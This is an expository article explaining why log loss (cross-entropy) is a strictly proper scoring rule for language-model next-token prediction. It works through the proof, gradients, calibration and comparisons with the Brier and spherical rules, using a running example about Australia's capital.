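# Log loss as a strictly proper scoring rule for next-token prediction

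## What a language model predicts, and how it is scored

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The first stage of training, pretraining, consists only of prediction. The model processes enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and at each point gives probabilities for the next word. A formula compares those probabilities with the word that did follow and produces a number, the loss, which the training procedure reduces by adjusting the model. The usual formula is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which statisticians knew as a way to score probability forecasts long before language models existed.

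### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in or produce, often a hundred thousand or more. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve words of a German title by Einstein, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia).

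The context is the sequence of tokens before the one to be predicted. Given a context x, a language model assigns a probability q(y | x) to each possible next token y in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

A neural network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer yields one raw number per token, a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

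q(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The logits for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Because exponentials are always positive, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

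Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, a large collection of text. Canberra follows 700 times, Sydney 200 times and Melbourne 100 times, and each name counts as one token. These frequencies form a distribution, p, with values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Researchers can count such frequencies in a model's real training data, and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses the term "empirical next-token distribution" for the result. A model could reproduce p with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for the three cities and very low logits for everything else. Canberra is the capital whatever the corpus contains, but p describes what writers put after those five words, including their mistakes.

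### Prediction from real text

Pretraining needs no human labels because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, explains that a chunk of five tokens gives four predictions: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on to the fifth. The network makes all these predictions in one pass, and a causal mask prevents each position from using the tokens after it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a model can also predict a document's first token if developers put a special start marker before it.

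Each of these predictions uses the real text as its context. If a model gives Sydney 90% and the document reads Canberra, the next prediction still starts from "The capital of Australia is Canberra". This practice is called teacher forcing. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for language models that use the transformer, the dominant type of network.

Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used around 1950 to study how predictable English is. A player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each wrong guess and continuing from the correct text. In pretraining, the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary instead of making a single guess. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that the token that came next would have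 received more probability. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and its prediction of nearly every one was scored.

To generate text, a program picks a token from the next-token distribution, usually at random in proportion to the model's probabilities or an adjusted version of them. It then adds the token to the context and runs the model again. From the second new token onward, the context contains the model's own output, and pretraining never scores predictions made from such a context.

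### Paying a forecaster

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The choice of rule matters, for example, to a weather forecaster whose pay depends only on the probability of rain she announced and whether it rained.

Suppose that her employer pays her 100 dollars times the probability she gave to whatever happened. She earns more when she put more weight on the right outcome, but she can also raise her average pay by exaggerating. If she believes that the chance of rain is 70% and says so, she earns 70 dollars with probability 0.7 and 30 dollars with probability 0.3, which is 58 dollars on average. If she announces 100% instead, she earns 100 dollars with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, which is 70 dollars on average.

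Meteorologists complained for decades that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", as Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau put it, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a rule meant to remove this temptation. For each possible outcome, the rule squares the difference between the announced probability and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it did not), then adds up the squares. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Ten real rain forecasts in the paper averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to announce 30% every time, for a score of 0.42.

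Brier's score and log loss are both strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward to maximize, but most of the more recent work treats it as a penalty to minimize, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Language modelling also treats the score as a penalty, which is why it is called a "loss".

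A pretrained model is in roughly the same position as the forecaster, with the context as the information available this evening and the next token as tomorrow's weather. But the weather example has only two possible outcomes, while the next token can be any entry in the vocabulary. The model also has no private belief that it might misreport to get a better score. Instead, training adjusts its weights so that it predicts distributions with lower loss.

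### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred:

loss = −ln q(y | x)

With natural logarithms, log loss is measured in nats. A token that had probability 1 would have a loss of 0, while a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who gave a 100% chance of rain would receive an infinite penalty on a dry day. A language model avoids an infinite loss because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

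Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. Suppose the text reads Canberra and two models both gave Canberra 0.7, but one put the remaining 0.3 on Sydney and the other put it on *banana*. Both lose 0.36 nats. The second model gets a higher loss than the first only when the text reads Sydney. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, call this property locality and point out that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule that has it. Locality is a large part of why the rule suits language, because there are far too many possible sequences to compute a score that depends on all their probabilities.

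A single loss says little about a model, because an unlikely token sometimes does come up. What training reduces is the average. Take a model that leans harder toward the right answer than the corpus does, with 0.9 on Canberra and 0.05 on each of the other cities:

| Next token | Share in corpus, p | Model's probability, q | Loss when it occurs, −ln q | Share × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
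| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

The last column adds up to 0.97 nats. That is the model's average log loss over the 1,000 occurrences, and it is the cross-entropy of q relative to p:

H(p, q) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln q(y | x) = 0.97

Programmers also use "cross-entropy" for the loss on a single token. Jurafsky and Martin show why the two uses agree. For one position in one text, the "correct" distribution puts 1 on the token that occurred and 0 on all the others, so the cross-entropy sum reduces to −ln q for that token. During training the computer averages these single-token losses over many positions.

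Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who announces p itself. In the example the losses are 0.36 for Canberra, 1.61 for Sydney and 2.30 for Melbourne, and weighting them by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) = 0.80

This number depends only on the text, not on any model. It measures how unpredictable the next token is to someone who knows only the context and how often each token follows it. It would be zero if the next token were always "Canberra".

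The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the gap between the two figures, the extra average loss that comes from using q when the frequencies are p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y | x) ln [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] = 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17

When the text reads Canberra, the model that gives Canberra 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the corpus frequencies. Its extra loss on the other 300 occasions outweighs this gain, mainly because its loss is 3.00 instead of 1.61 when the text reads Sydney. Putting extra probability on the true capital of Australia therefore raises the model's average loss by 0.17 nats per occurrence, because log loss compares the prediction only with the text.

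### Calibration

A scoring rule scores each forecast once its outcome is known. Calibration compares the stated probabilities with what happened over a long record of forecasts. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

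Forecasters can fail this test badly. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts still carried information, since rain was more frequent when the stated chance was higher, but the stated probabilities needed adjusting. Conversely, Dawid notes that a forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

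The same check works for next tokens. Across the 1,000 occurrences of "The capital of Australia is", a model that gives 70%, 20% and 10% is calibrated. The model that gives 90%, 5% and 5% is miscalibrated, because its 90% token appears 70% of the time and its 5% tokens appear 15% of the time on average. Calibration has several formal definitions, some stricter than others, which differ in how they group forecasts before comparing them with outcomes.

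### Base models

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Its behaviour can surprise people who know only chatbots. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two outputs from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the English sentence and had the dog cross the road. These outputs are useless as answers, but they are reasonable predictions of text, because on the web one exercise often follows another.

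Developers therefore train the model further through instruction tuning, using a smaller, curated set of instructions, each paired with a good response. The score is still log loss on the next token, but usually only the tokens of the response count. The model is now trained to match the frequencies in the curated set, which can differ greatly from those of the web.

Training commonly continues with two more stages, which don't compare the model's predictions with text frequencies. In preference alignment, people or other models choose the better of two responses, and training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward when a checkable answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, is correct. If either stage included a question about Australia's capital, training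 would always favor the answer Canberra and push its probability toward 1, regardless of the 200 documents that continue with Sydney.

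## Why log loss is minimized only by the true probabilities

If 1,000 pretraining documents contain "The capital of Australia is", and 700 continue with Canberra, 200 with Sydney and 100 with Melbourne, then the next-token distribution with the lowest expected log loss for that context is 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Every other distribution has a higher expected loss. A few lines of algebra prove that, for any vocabulary and any next-token distribution p, only predicting p minimizes expected log loss. The proof assumes only that the next token follows p, and what p refers to for a real language model is a separate question.

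### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let S(q, y) be the loss of a forecaster who reports the distribution q when the outcome is y. If outcomes follow p, her expected loss is

S(q, p) = Σ_y p(y) S(q, y)

A scoring rule is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and every q. It is strictly proper if, in addition, equality holds only when q = p. The definition covers every p because whoever sets the rule doesn't know the true distribution, so truthful reporting must be optimal whatever that distribution is.

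A proper scoring rule can still give a forecaster no incentive to be honest. In *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes from 2019–2020, Border gives the example of a constant payment. A forecaster who earns 50 dollars whatever she announces neither gains nor loses by being honest. Border also notes that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper when you multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. Measuring log loss in bits instead of nats therefore changes the size of the loss but not the best report.

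### The proof

Start from the expected log loss of a report q when the truth is p. Since ln q(y) equals ln p(y) minus ln [p(y)/q(y)], the sum splits in two:

S(q, p) = −Σ_y p(y) ln q(y)
= −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y) + Σ_y p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]
= H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The sums run over the tokens with p(y) above zero, because the others never occur and add nothing to the average. If q gives probability zero to a token that can occur, the expected loss is infinite and q can't be the best report, so we can assume in the rest of the proof that q(y) is positive for every token in the sums.

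The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on q, so the choice of q affects only the KL divergence. It remains to show that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. (The straight line t − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at t = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.) Putting t = q(y)/p(y) gives

−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)]
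≤ Σ_y p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1]
= Σ_y q(y) − Σ_y p(y)
≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The last step holds because p sums to 1 over these tokens and q sums to at most 1. So KL(p ‖ q) is at least zero. If it equals zero, both inequalities are equalities, and the first is an equality only if q(y)/p(y) = 1 for every token that can occur. Those tokens then have total probability 1 under q, so every other token has probability 0 and q = p.

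In the Canberra example, the reported probabilities q are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the true probabilities p are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios q/p are 1.29, 0.25 and 0.5, and their natural logarithms are 0.25, −1.39 and −0.69. The average of these logarithms, weighted by p, is −0.171, which is minus the KL divergence.

Training averages a language model's loss over many contexts. The argument applies to each context separately, so the average is lowest when q(y | x) matches p(y | x) in every context that occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel state that a rule is strictly proper exactly when its average over contexts is minimized only by the true conditional distributions. Contexts with probability zero don't affect the average, so the theorem puts no condition on predictions there.

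The theorem covers only the exact minimum, which no trained model reaches, but a small excess loss still limits the error in the probabilities. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, express this with Pinsker's inequality, KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 2 TV(p, q)². TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of tokens. If a model's expected loss in some context is 0.02 nats above the entropy, its probability for any set of next tokens is off by at most 0.1.

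Reporting probabilities close to the true ones, however, raises the expected loss very little. In the Canberra example, reporting 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10 adds about 0.0003 nats.

### The same result from the gradient

Training never computes p or the KL divergence. It computes a derivative for each logit, and these derivatives lead to the same place. In terms of logits, the loss on a token y is

−ln q(y | x) = −z_y + ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

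The derivative of the second term with respect to the logit z_v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum, which is the predicted probability q(v | x). The first term adds −1 if v is the token that occurred, so the derivative of the loss is q(v | x) − 1 for that token and q(v | x) for every other token.

For a model that reports 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the 1,000 occurrences of the Canberra context produce these derivatives:

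| Next token in the text | Occurrences | Canberra's logit | Sydney's logit | Melbourne's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 700 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Sydney | 200 | +0.90 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Melbourne | 100 | +0.90 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| Average | | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Training moves each logit opposite to the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. An occurrence of Canberra raises Canberra's logit only slightly, because the model had already given it a probability of 0.9, and an occurrence of Sydney or Melbourne lowers Canberra's logit by nine times as much. On average, Canberra's logit goes down and the other two go up.

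Each average in the last row equals q(v | x) − p(v | x), so the averages are all zero only when q and p are equal. Single occurrences still have nonzero derivatives at that point. Each occurrence of Canberra pushes the Canberra logit up with strength 0.3, and each occurrence of another city pushes it down with strength 0.7. These cancel in the average because 700 × 0.3 = 300 × 0.7.

The proof finds the minimum for a model that can report any distribution in each context. A real network may be unable to reach that minimum because its weights affect the logits of many contexts at once. Training may settle where any small change of weights that lowers the loss in some contexts raises it at least as much in others.

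### Rules with a different optimum

Some natural-looking rules are improper, including the linear rule that rewarded the weather forecaster for exaggerating. In the Canberra example, reporting the true probabilities scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while assigning probability 1 to Canberra scores 0.70. The table compares the linear rule with four others. The first two rows are losses, where lower is better, and the rest are rewards.

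| Rule | Report 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | Report 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | Report 1 / 0 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.802 | 0.972 | infinite |
| Brier loss | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| Spherical reward | 0.735 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Linear reward | 0.540 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Top-token accuracy | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The spherical reward is the linear reward divided by the length of the reported probability vector, √(Σ_v q(v)²). More confident reports have longer vectors, and dividing by that length is enough to make the rule strictly proper.

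If an evaluator measures accuracy by drawing the model's answer at random from its distribution, the chance that the answer matches the text is Σ_y p(y) q(y). This is the linear rule again, and the best report is certainty in the most common answer. If the evaluator instead checks only whether the model's most probable token is the one that occurred, all three reports in the table score 0.70, as would a report of 0.34 for Canberra and 0.33 for each of the others. Gneiting and Raftery classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. The true probabilities get the best expected score, but so does any report that ranks the same token first, so training on this score alone would not favor 0.7 over 0.99.

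Processing the scores afterwards can also make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often convert a forecaster's average score into a skill score, which is 0 for a reference forecast, such as the local climate record, and 1 for a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, at least, the advantage of hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows.

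Label smoothing moves the optimum on purpose. Developers use it to discourage overconfident predictions, especially when training data are scarce. With a smoothing factor ε and m possible tokens, the training procedure acts as if the token that occurred had probability 1 − ε + ε/m and every other token had ε/m. Shao and colleagues show that the expected smoothed loss is the ordinary expected loss under a different truth:

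p_ε(y) = (1 − ε) p(y) + ε/m

The best report is therefore p_ε. With ε = 0.1 and three tokens, this gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1/3 = 0.663 for Canberra, 0.213 for Sydney and 0.123 for Melbourne. The distortion is larger with a larger vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the best report for Canberra would be 0.63, and a tenth of the probability would be spread evenly across the vocabulary, almost all of it on tokens that never follow those words.

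Even so, smoothing can improve translation. Shao and colleagues measured an average BLEU score of 32.81 without smoothing and 33.91 with it on translation into English from ten languages, with only about 200,000 sentence pairs for each. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

### From Brier to a general theorem

Histories of proper scoring rules usually begin with Brier in 1950, though Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow. In 1952 I. J. Good proved that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy described all the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes, though according to Border he gave no proof. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made proper rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Gneiting and Raftery extended McCarthy's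 and Savage's result to outcomes of any kind.

Their theorem also gives a way to construct strictly proper losses. The construction starts with any strictly concave function H of the probabilities, one whose graph curves downward like a dome. For each report q, a flat plane touches the dome at q and lies above it everywhere else. The loss when y occurs is the plane's height above the corner where y has probability 1, so the expected loss under p is the plane's height above the point p. That height equals H(p) when q = p and is greater for any other q. Starting from the entropy −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y) gives log loss, and starting from 1 − Σ_y p(y)² gives the Brier score.

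### Why log loss rather than Brier or spherical

The recipe yields infinitely many strictly proper rules, all minimized by the true probabilities, so strict propriety alone can't explain why language modelling settled on log loss. One reason is that log loss is local, meaning it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

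Suppose that the loss is f(q(y)) for some smooth function f. If the true probabilities p minimize the expected loss, moving a little probability from one token to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, so p(y) f′(p(y)) must have the same value for every token. With three outcomes, two of the probabilities can be any positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so t f′(t) must be the same for all t between 0 and 1. Only functions of the form f(t) = −c ln t + d satisfy this. With two outcomes, t f′(t) only has to have the same value at a and 1 − a, and many rules satisfy that condition, including Brier's. Waghmare and Ziegel derive the same result from the general theorem and credit it to Bernardo (1979).

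Some forecasters regard locality as a defect. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give credit for a near miss, such as a high probability for 21 degrees on a day that reached 22. For a single next token, locality doesn't save much work, since softmax computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Locality matters for whole texts, where a non-local rule would need a sum over all V^T possible texts of length T, with V the vocabulary size.

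Log loss avoids that sum because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln q(y_1, …, y_T) = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

If a model assigns probability 0.7 to "Canberra" and then 0.5 to a full stop, the two-token continuation has probability 0.35 and a log loss of 1.05 nats, the sum of the token losses 0.36 and 0.69. Token losses add up in the same way to the log loss of a whole text, so minimizing their total maximizes the probability of the corpus, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The way the tokenizer splits a word doesn't change this sum, as long as the probabilities of the pieces multiply to the probability of the word. Token-level Brier losses don't add up to the Brier loss of the text.

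Log loss also differs from the other rules in how it treats rare tokens. For yes-or-no events, every proper rule amounts to a weighted collection of simple decisions, such as carrying an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds some threshold c. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Schervish, give the weights, which are equal across thresholds for the Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for log loss. The log loss weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 1,000 at one in a thousand.

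Log loss and quadratic loss (half the Brier score) can differ greatly when the vocabulary is large. Haghtalab and colleagues consider N possible outcomes, where the true distribution is uniform over half of them and the forecast is uniform over the other half. The forecast gives zero probability to every outcome that can occur, so its log loss is infinite, but its quadratic loss exceeds the minimum by only 2/N, or 0.00002 when N is 100,000.

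Every real model is imperfect, so the choice of rule also determines which of two models counts as better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data. In the Canberra example, suppose one model reports 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another reports 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, which gives Canberra its true probability but Melbourne almost none. The second report has the worse expected log loss, at 0.380 nats above the entropy compared with 0.171 for the first, but the better expected Brier score, at 0.020 above the minimum compared with 0.065.

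### Training language models with the other rules

Shao and colleagues applied two alternatives to log loss, the Brier and spherical scores, to each next-token prediction, which avoids the sum over whole texts. The true probabilities are still optimal, because a model that has every conditional probability right also has the probability of every text right. They then trained transformers from scratch on two translation datasets, English to German with 4.5 million sentence pairs and English to French with 35.8 million, and on 311,000 news articles with summaries. On all three, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and had the best final results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score.

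Shao and colleagues suggest that the other hyperparameters, which earlier researchers had chosen for log loss, may have suited log loss best. They also point to log loss's larger gradients early in training. If a new model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the derivative of log loss with respect to the correct token's logit is almost −1. For the Brier score it is about −2/32,000, or −0.00006, because softmax scales the derivative by the token's current probability. The Brier score therefore barely corrects a model that is badly wrong.

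The order changed when training started with log loss and switched to another rule for the last part, with the same total number of steps. On English to German, BLEU rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. On English to French, it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with the Brier score and to 42.09 with the spherical score. An improper rule from earlier work by Shao, which sharpens the model's distribution, reached 27.80 on German and 42.05 on French, so a gain in BLEU doesn't require a proper rule.

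The gains were larger for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which Meta had already pretrained with log loss. Here the alternative rules replaced log loss only in instruction tuning, on 52,000 examples. The 7B model's average BLEU over four translation directions was 17.6 after tuning with log loss, 20.9 with the Brier score and 21.0 with the spherical score. For the 13B model, the figures were 20.7, 22.4 and 22.1. On summaries, the 7B model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was 28.66 with log loss, 32.15 with Brier and 30.89 with spherical. In open-ended conversation, the Brier and spherical models did better at extraction and reasoning, while the log-loss model did better at writing, roleplay and science questions.

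These results are weak evidence that the probabilities were more accurate. BLEU and ROUGE compare one generated text with a human one, and the generation program searches for a highly probable output, so a sharper distribution can raise the score without being closer to the truth. When Shao and colleagues followed the English–German model through the last phase of training, its Brier and spherical scores improved along with BLEU, but its log score got much worse. The experiments support pretraining with log loss but don't settle what is best afterwards.

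### Finite samples and small models

The proof concerns expected loss, but developers only see an average over a sample. Haghtalab and colleagues argue that this average can mislead when there are many more possible outcomes than samples, as there are for English sentences. Suppose that 100,000 outcomes are equally likely, and a forecast gives zero probability to one of them and equal probability to the others. A sample of 1,000 outcomes will miss the excluded one 99% of the time. When it does, the forecast's measured loss is ln 99,999, slightly lower than the true distribution's ln 100,000, even though the forecast's expected loss is infinite. Softmax rules out a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability can still make the gap between measured and expected loss arbitrarily large.

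The ranking of forecasts is more reliable than the measured loss. The number of samples needed for log loss to rank the truth ahead of a particular rival, with high probability, depends on the distance between them but not on the number of possible outcomes. This holds for one rival chosen in advance, but training searches an enormous number of weight settings, and some of them can fit the sample better than the truth does.

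Haghtalab and colleagues propose considering only calibrated forecasts, in which the outcomes given probability t have a true probability of t on average. Such a forecast can't give any outcome less than 1/N of its true probability, where N is the number of outcomes, which limits the loss a rare outcome can cause. The number of samples needed to measure log loss reliably then grows only as a power of ln N. Under this restriction, several other local losses that aren't proper in general, including ln ln(1/q), also become strictly proper.

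They also built an example in which log loss has a drawback even without sampling error. The data were 36,663 common English words with their frequencies, plus 16,409 French and German words that made up about 12% of the total. The model predicted each character of a word from the two before it, which is too little context to represent the real distribution. They fit one version by minimizing log loss exactly. For the other, they first raised the word frequencies to the power 1.4, which gives common words more weight, and then minimized log loss on the result.

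| | True distribution | Trained on log loss | Trained with common words boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss (nats per word) | 7.45 | 11.25 | 12.26 |
| Probability on the English words | 87.8% | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| Distinct English words in 10,000 samples | 2,497 | 815 | 957 |

The model with the lower log loss put more than half of its probability on strings that weren't in the English list. Because log loss is so high for outcomes with very low probability, a model too simple to fit everything lowers its average loss by covering rare words, even though it then predicts common words less accurately. The example is tiny, and a modern network is far better at telling French from English. But no network fits all text exactly, so log loss still favours covering everything that occurs over getting the common cases exactly right.

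### In what sense log loss rewards true probabilities

A model that reports the true probabilities has the lowest expected log loss, but not always the lowest loss on a particular text. The overconfident model has the lower loss whenever the text reads Canberra, which is 70% of single occurrences. Over ten occurrences, it still has the lower total about 18% of the time. The model that reports the true probabilities reliably has the lower total only over many occurrences.

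The incentive to predict the true probabilities also doesn't give a model information it lacks. Suppose that a small network can't distinguish "The capital of Australia is" from "The capital of Austria is", and that the two contexts are equally common. After the first, the next word is Canberra with probability 0.7, Sydney with 0.2 and Melbourne with 0.1. After the second, it is always Vienna. The network has to make the same prediction for both, and its best prediction is the average of the two distributions: 0.5 for Vienna, 0.35 for Canberra, 0.1 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. Its expected loss is 1.094 nats, compared with 0.401 for a model that can distinguish the countries. The difference, 0.693, is ln 2, the extra loss from not distinguishing two equally likely countries. Training will push the network to learn the distinction if some change to its weights would begin to separate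 the two contexts. Otherwise, the average remains its best prediction. The average also matches how often each word follows the two contexts overall, and this kind of match leads to calibration.

In pretraining, "reward" is shorthand for the fact that the expected loss falls when weight changes bring the network's probabilities closer to p, as measured by the KL divergence.

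## Which probabilities count as true

In the running example, "The capital of Australia is" occurs 1,000 times, so counting its continuations gives the distribution p that log loss rewards. But a model's context is often thousands of tokens long, and a context of that length usually occurs only once in the corpus. Counting then gives its single continuation a probability of 1, even if the writer could easily have chosen another word.

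### Contexts that occur once

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) measured how long a context can be before its count falls to zero in a corpus of 360 billion training tokens. For each token in a set of held-out documents, the paper reports the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the corpus. The median run was only six tokens long. For more than half of the tokens, every occurrence of the run in the corpus had the same continuation. Counting would predict that continuation with certainty, but the held-out text contained it only about 75% of the time. On the other 25%, a forecaster who trusted the counts would have an infinite log loss.

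Counting describes the sample, which is the training documents. The 75% reflects the source, which is the process of writing, publishing and collecting that produced those documents and could have produced others. Developers use held-out text to estimate a model's loss on new text because it is a second, smaller sample from the same source.

A large enough model could bring its loss on the sample close to zero by memorizing every unique document. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that only recites random training documents fails at the basic task of pretraining, which is to estimate the distribution p behind them. The paper also notes that matching p exactly would take a prohibitive amount of training data. Pretraining does push the model toward p as long as it sees each document only once. Each prediction then comes before the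 model has trained on that document, so each loss is in effect a loss on new text. Repeated passes over the same data weaken this effect and can lead to overfitting.

One way to give p a value for a single context is to ask many people for the next word. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used a dataset of such answers, with about 40 people responding to each of 2,687 contexts from 55 English passages. It compared the answers with the predictions of three models using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time. The distance between two halves of the human answers was 0.42, because about 20 answers are too few to estimate a distribution over words accurately.

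Better models might come closer to the human answers, but those answers would still be the wrong target. Someone guessing how a stranger's sentence continues tends to give an obvious word, while the writer knows what the sentence is meant to say. A model that predicted writers perfectly could therefore do poorly on this test.

### The objection that there is no true probability

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that the source distribution does not exist, at least where the data concern people. Dice and roulette wheels seem to have true probabilities because extra information hardly ever changes the odds. Social data lack this stability. If a true probability is a frequency in some population, it depends on which population one chooses, and sometimes on a handful of cases. Höltgen and Williamson imagine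 a lender with millions of records, only three of which match a very favourable profile. Two of these three borrowers defaulted, but the lender would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant because of that two-in-three frequency.

They also trained models to predict income from US census data, some on 2017 alone and others on 2014 to 2017. For about 10% of the people in the 2018 data, the predictions of the two versions of their tuned models differed by at least 10%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, so the data gave little reason to call either set of probabilities the true one.

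The argument is stronger for text, since a long context often occurs only once. The population could be everything on the web in 2024, or everything that English speakers might have written that year. Each choice can give a different p for the same context, and no observation can settle which is right.

Learning from a sample still makes sense without a true distribution. Höltgen and Williamson replace the distribution with a finite pool of real cases and draw the training set from that pool. They prove that if a classifier is not too flexible, its error rate on a large training set is close to its error rate on the rest of the pool for the great majority of possible draws. Their theorem covers yes-or-no predictions, not log loss, but a corpus can be viewed in the same way, as a draw from all the documents that developers might have collected.

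Calibration doesn't require a true probability either, as Dawid pointed out about weather forecasts in 1982. Any given day, like a long context, happens only once. An earlier proposal defined the true chance of rain as the frequency of rain on days alike in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those were. The calibration check avoids this problem by comparing the average announced probability with the share of days on which it rained. It can use any set of days, as long as whoever picks them decides whether to include each one before knowing if it rained. Otherwise they could pick only dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

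A developer can do the same with next tokens by collecting, from held-out documents, a million cases in which a model gave some token a probability of about 30%. If the tokens came up about 300,000 times, the 30% was accurate for the group, even if every context was unique. This doesn't show that 30% was right for any one context. For example, a forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day passes the check when all days are counted together. But if rain comes in spells, Dawid notes, she fails on the days that follow a rainy day.

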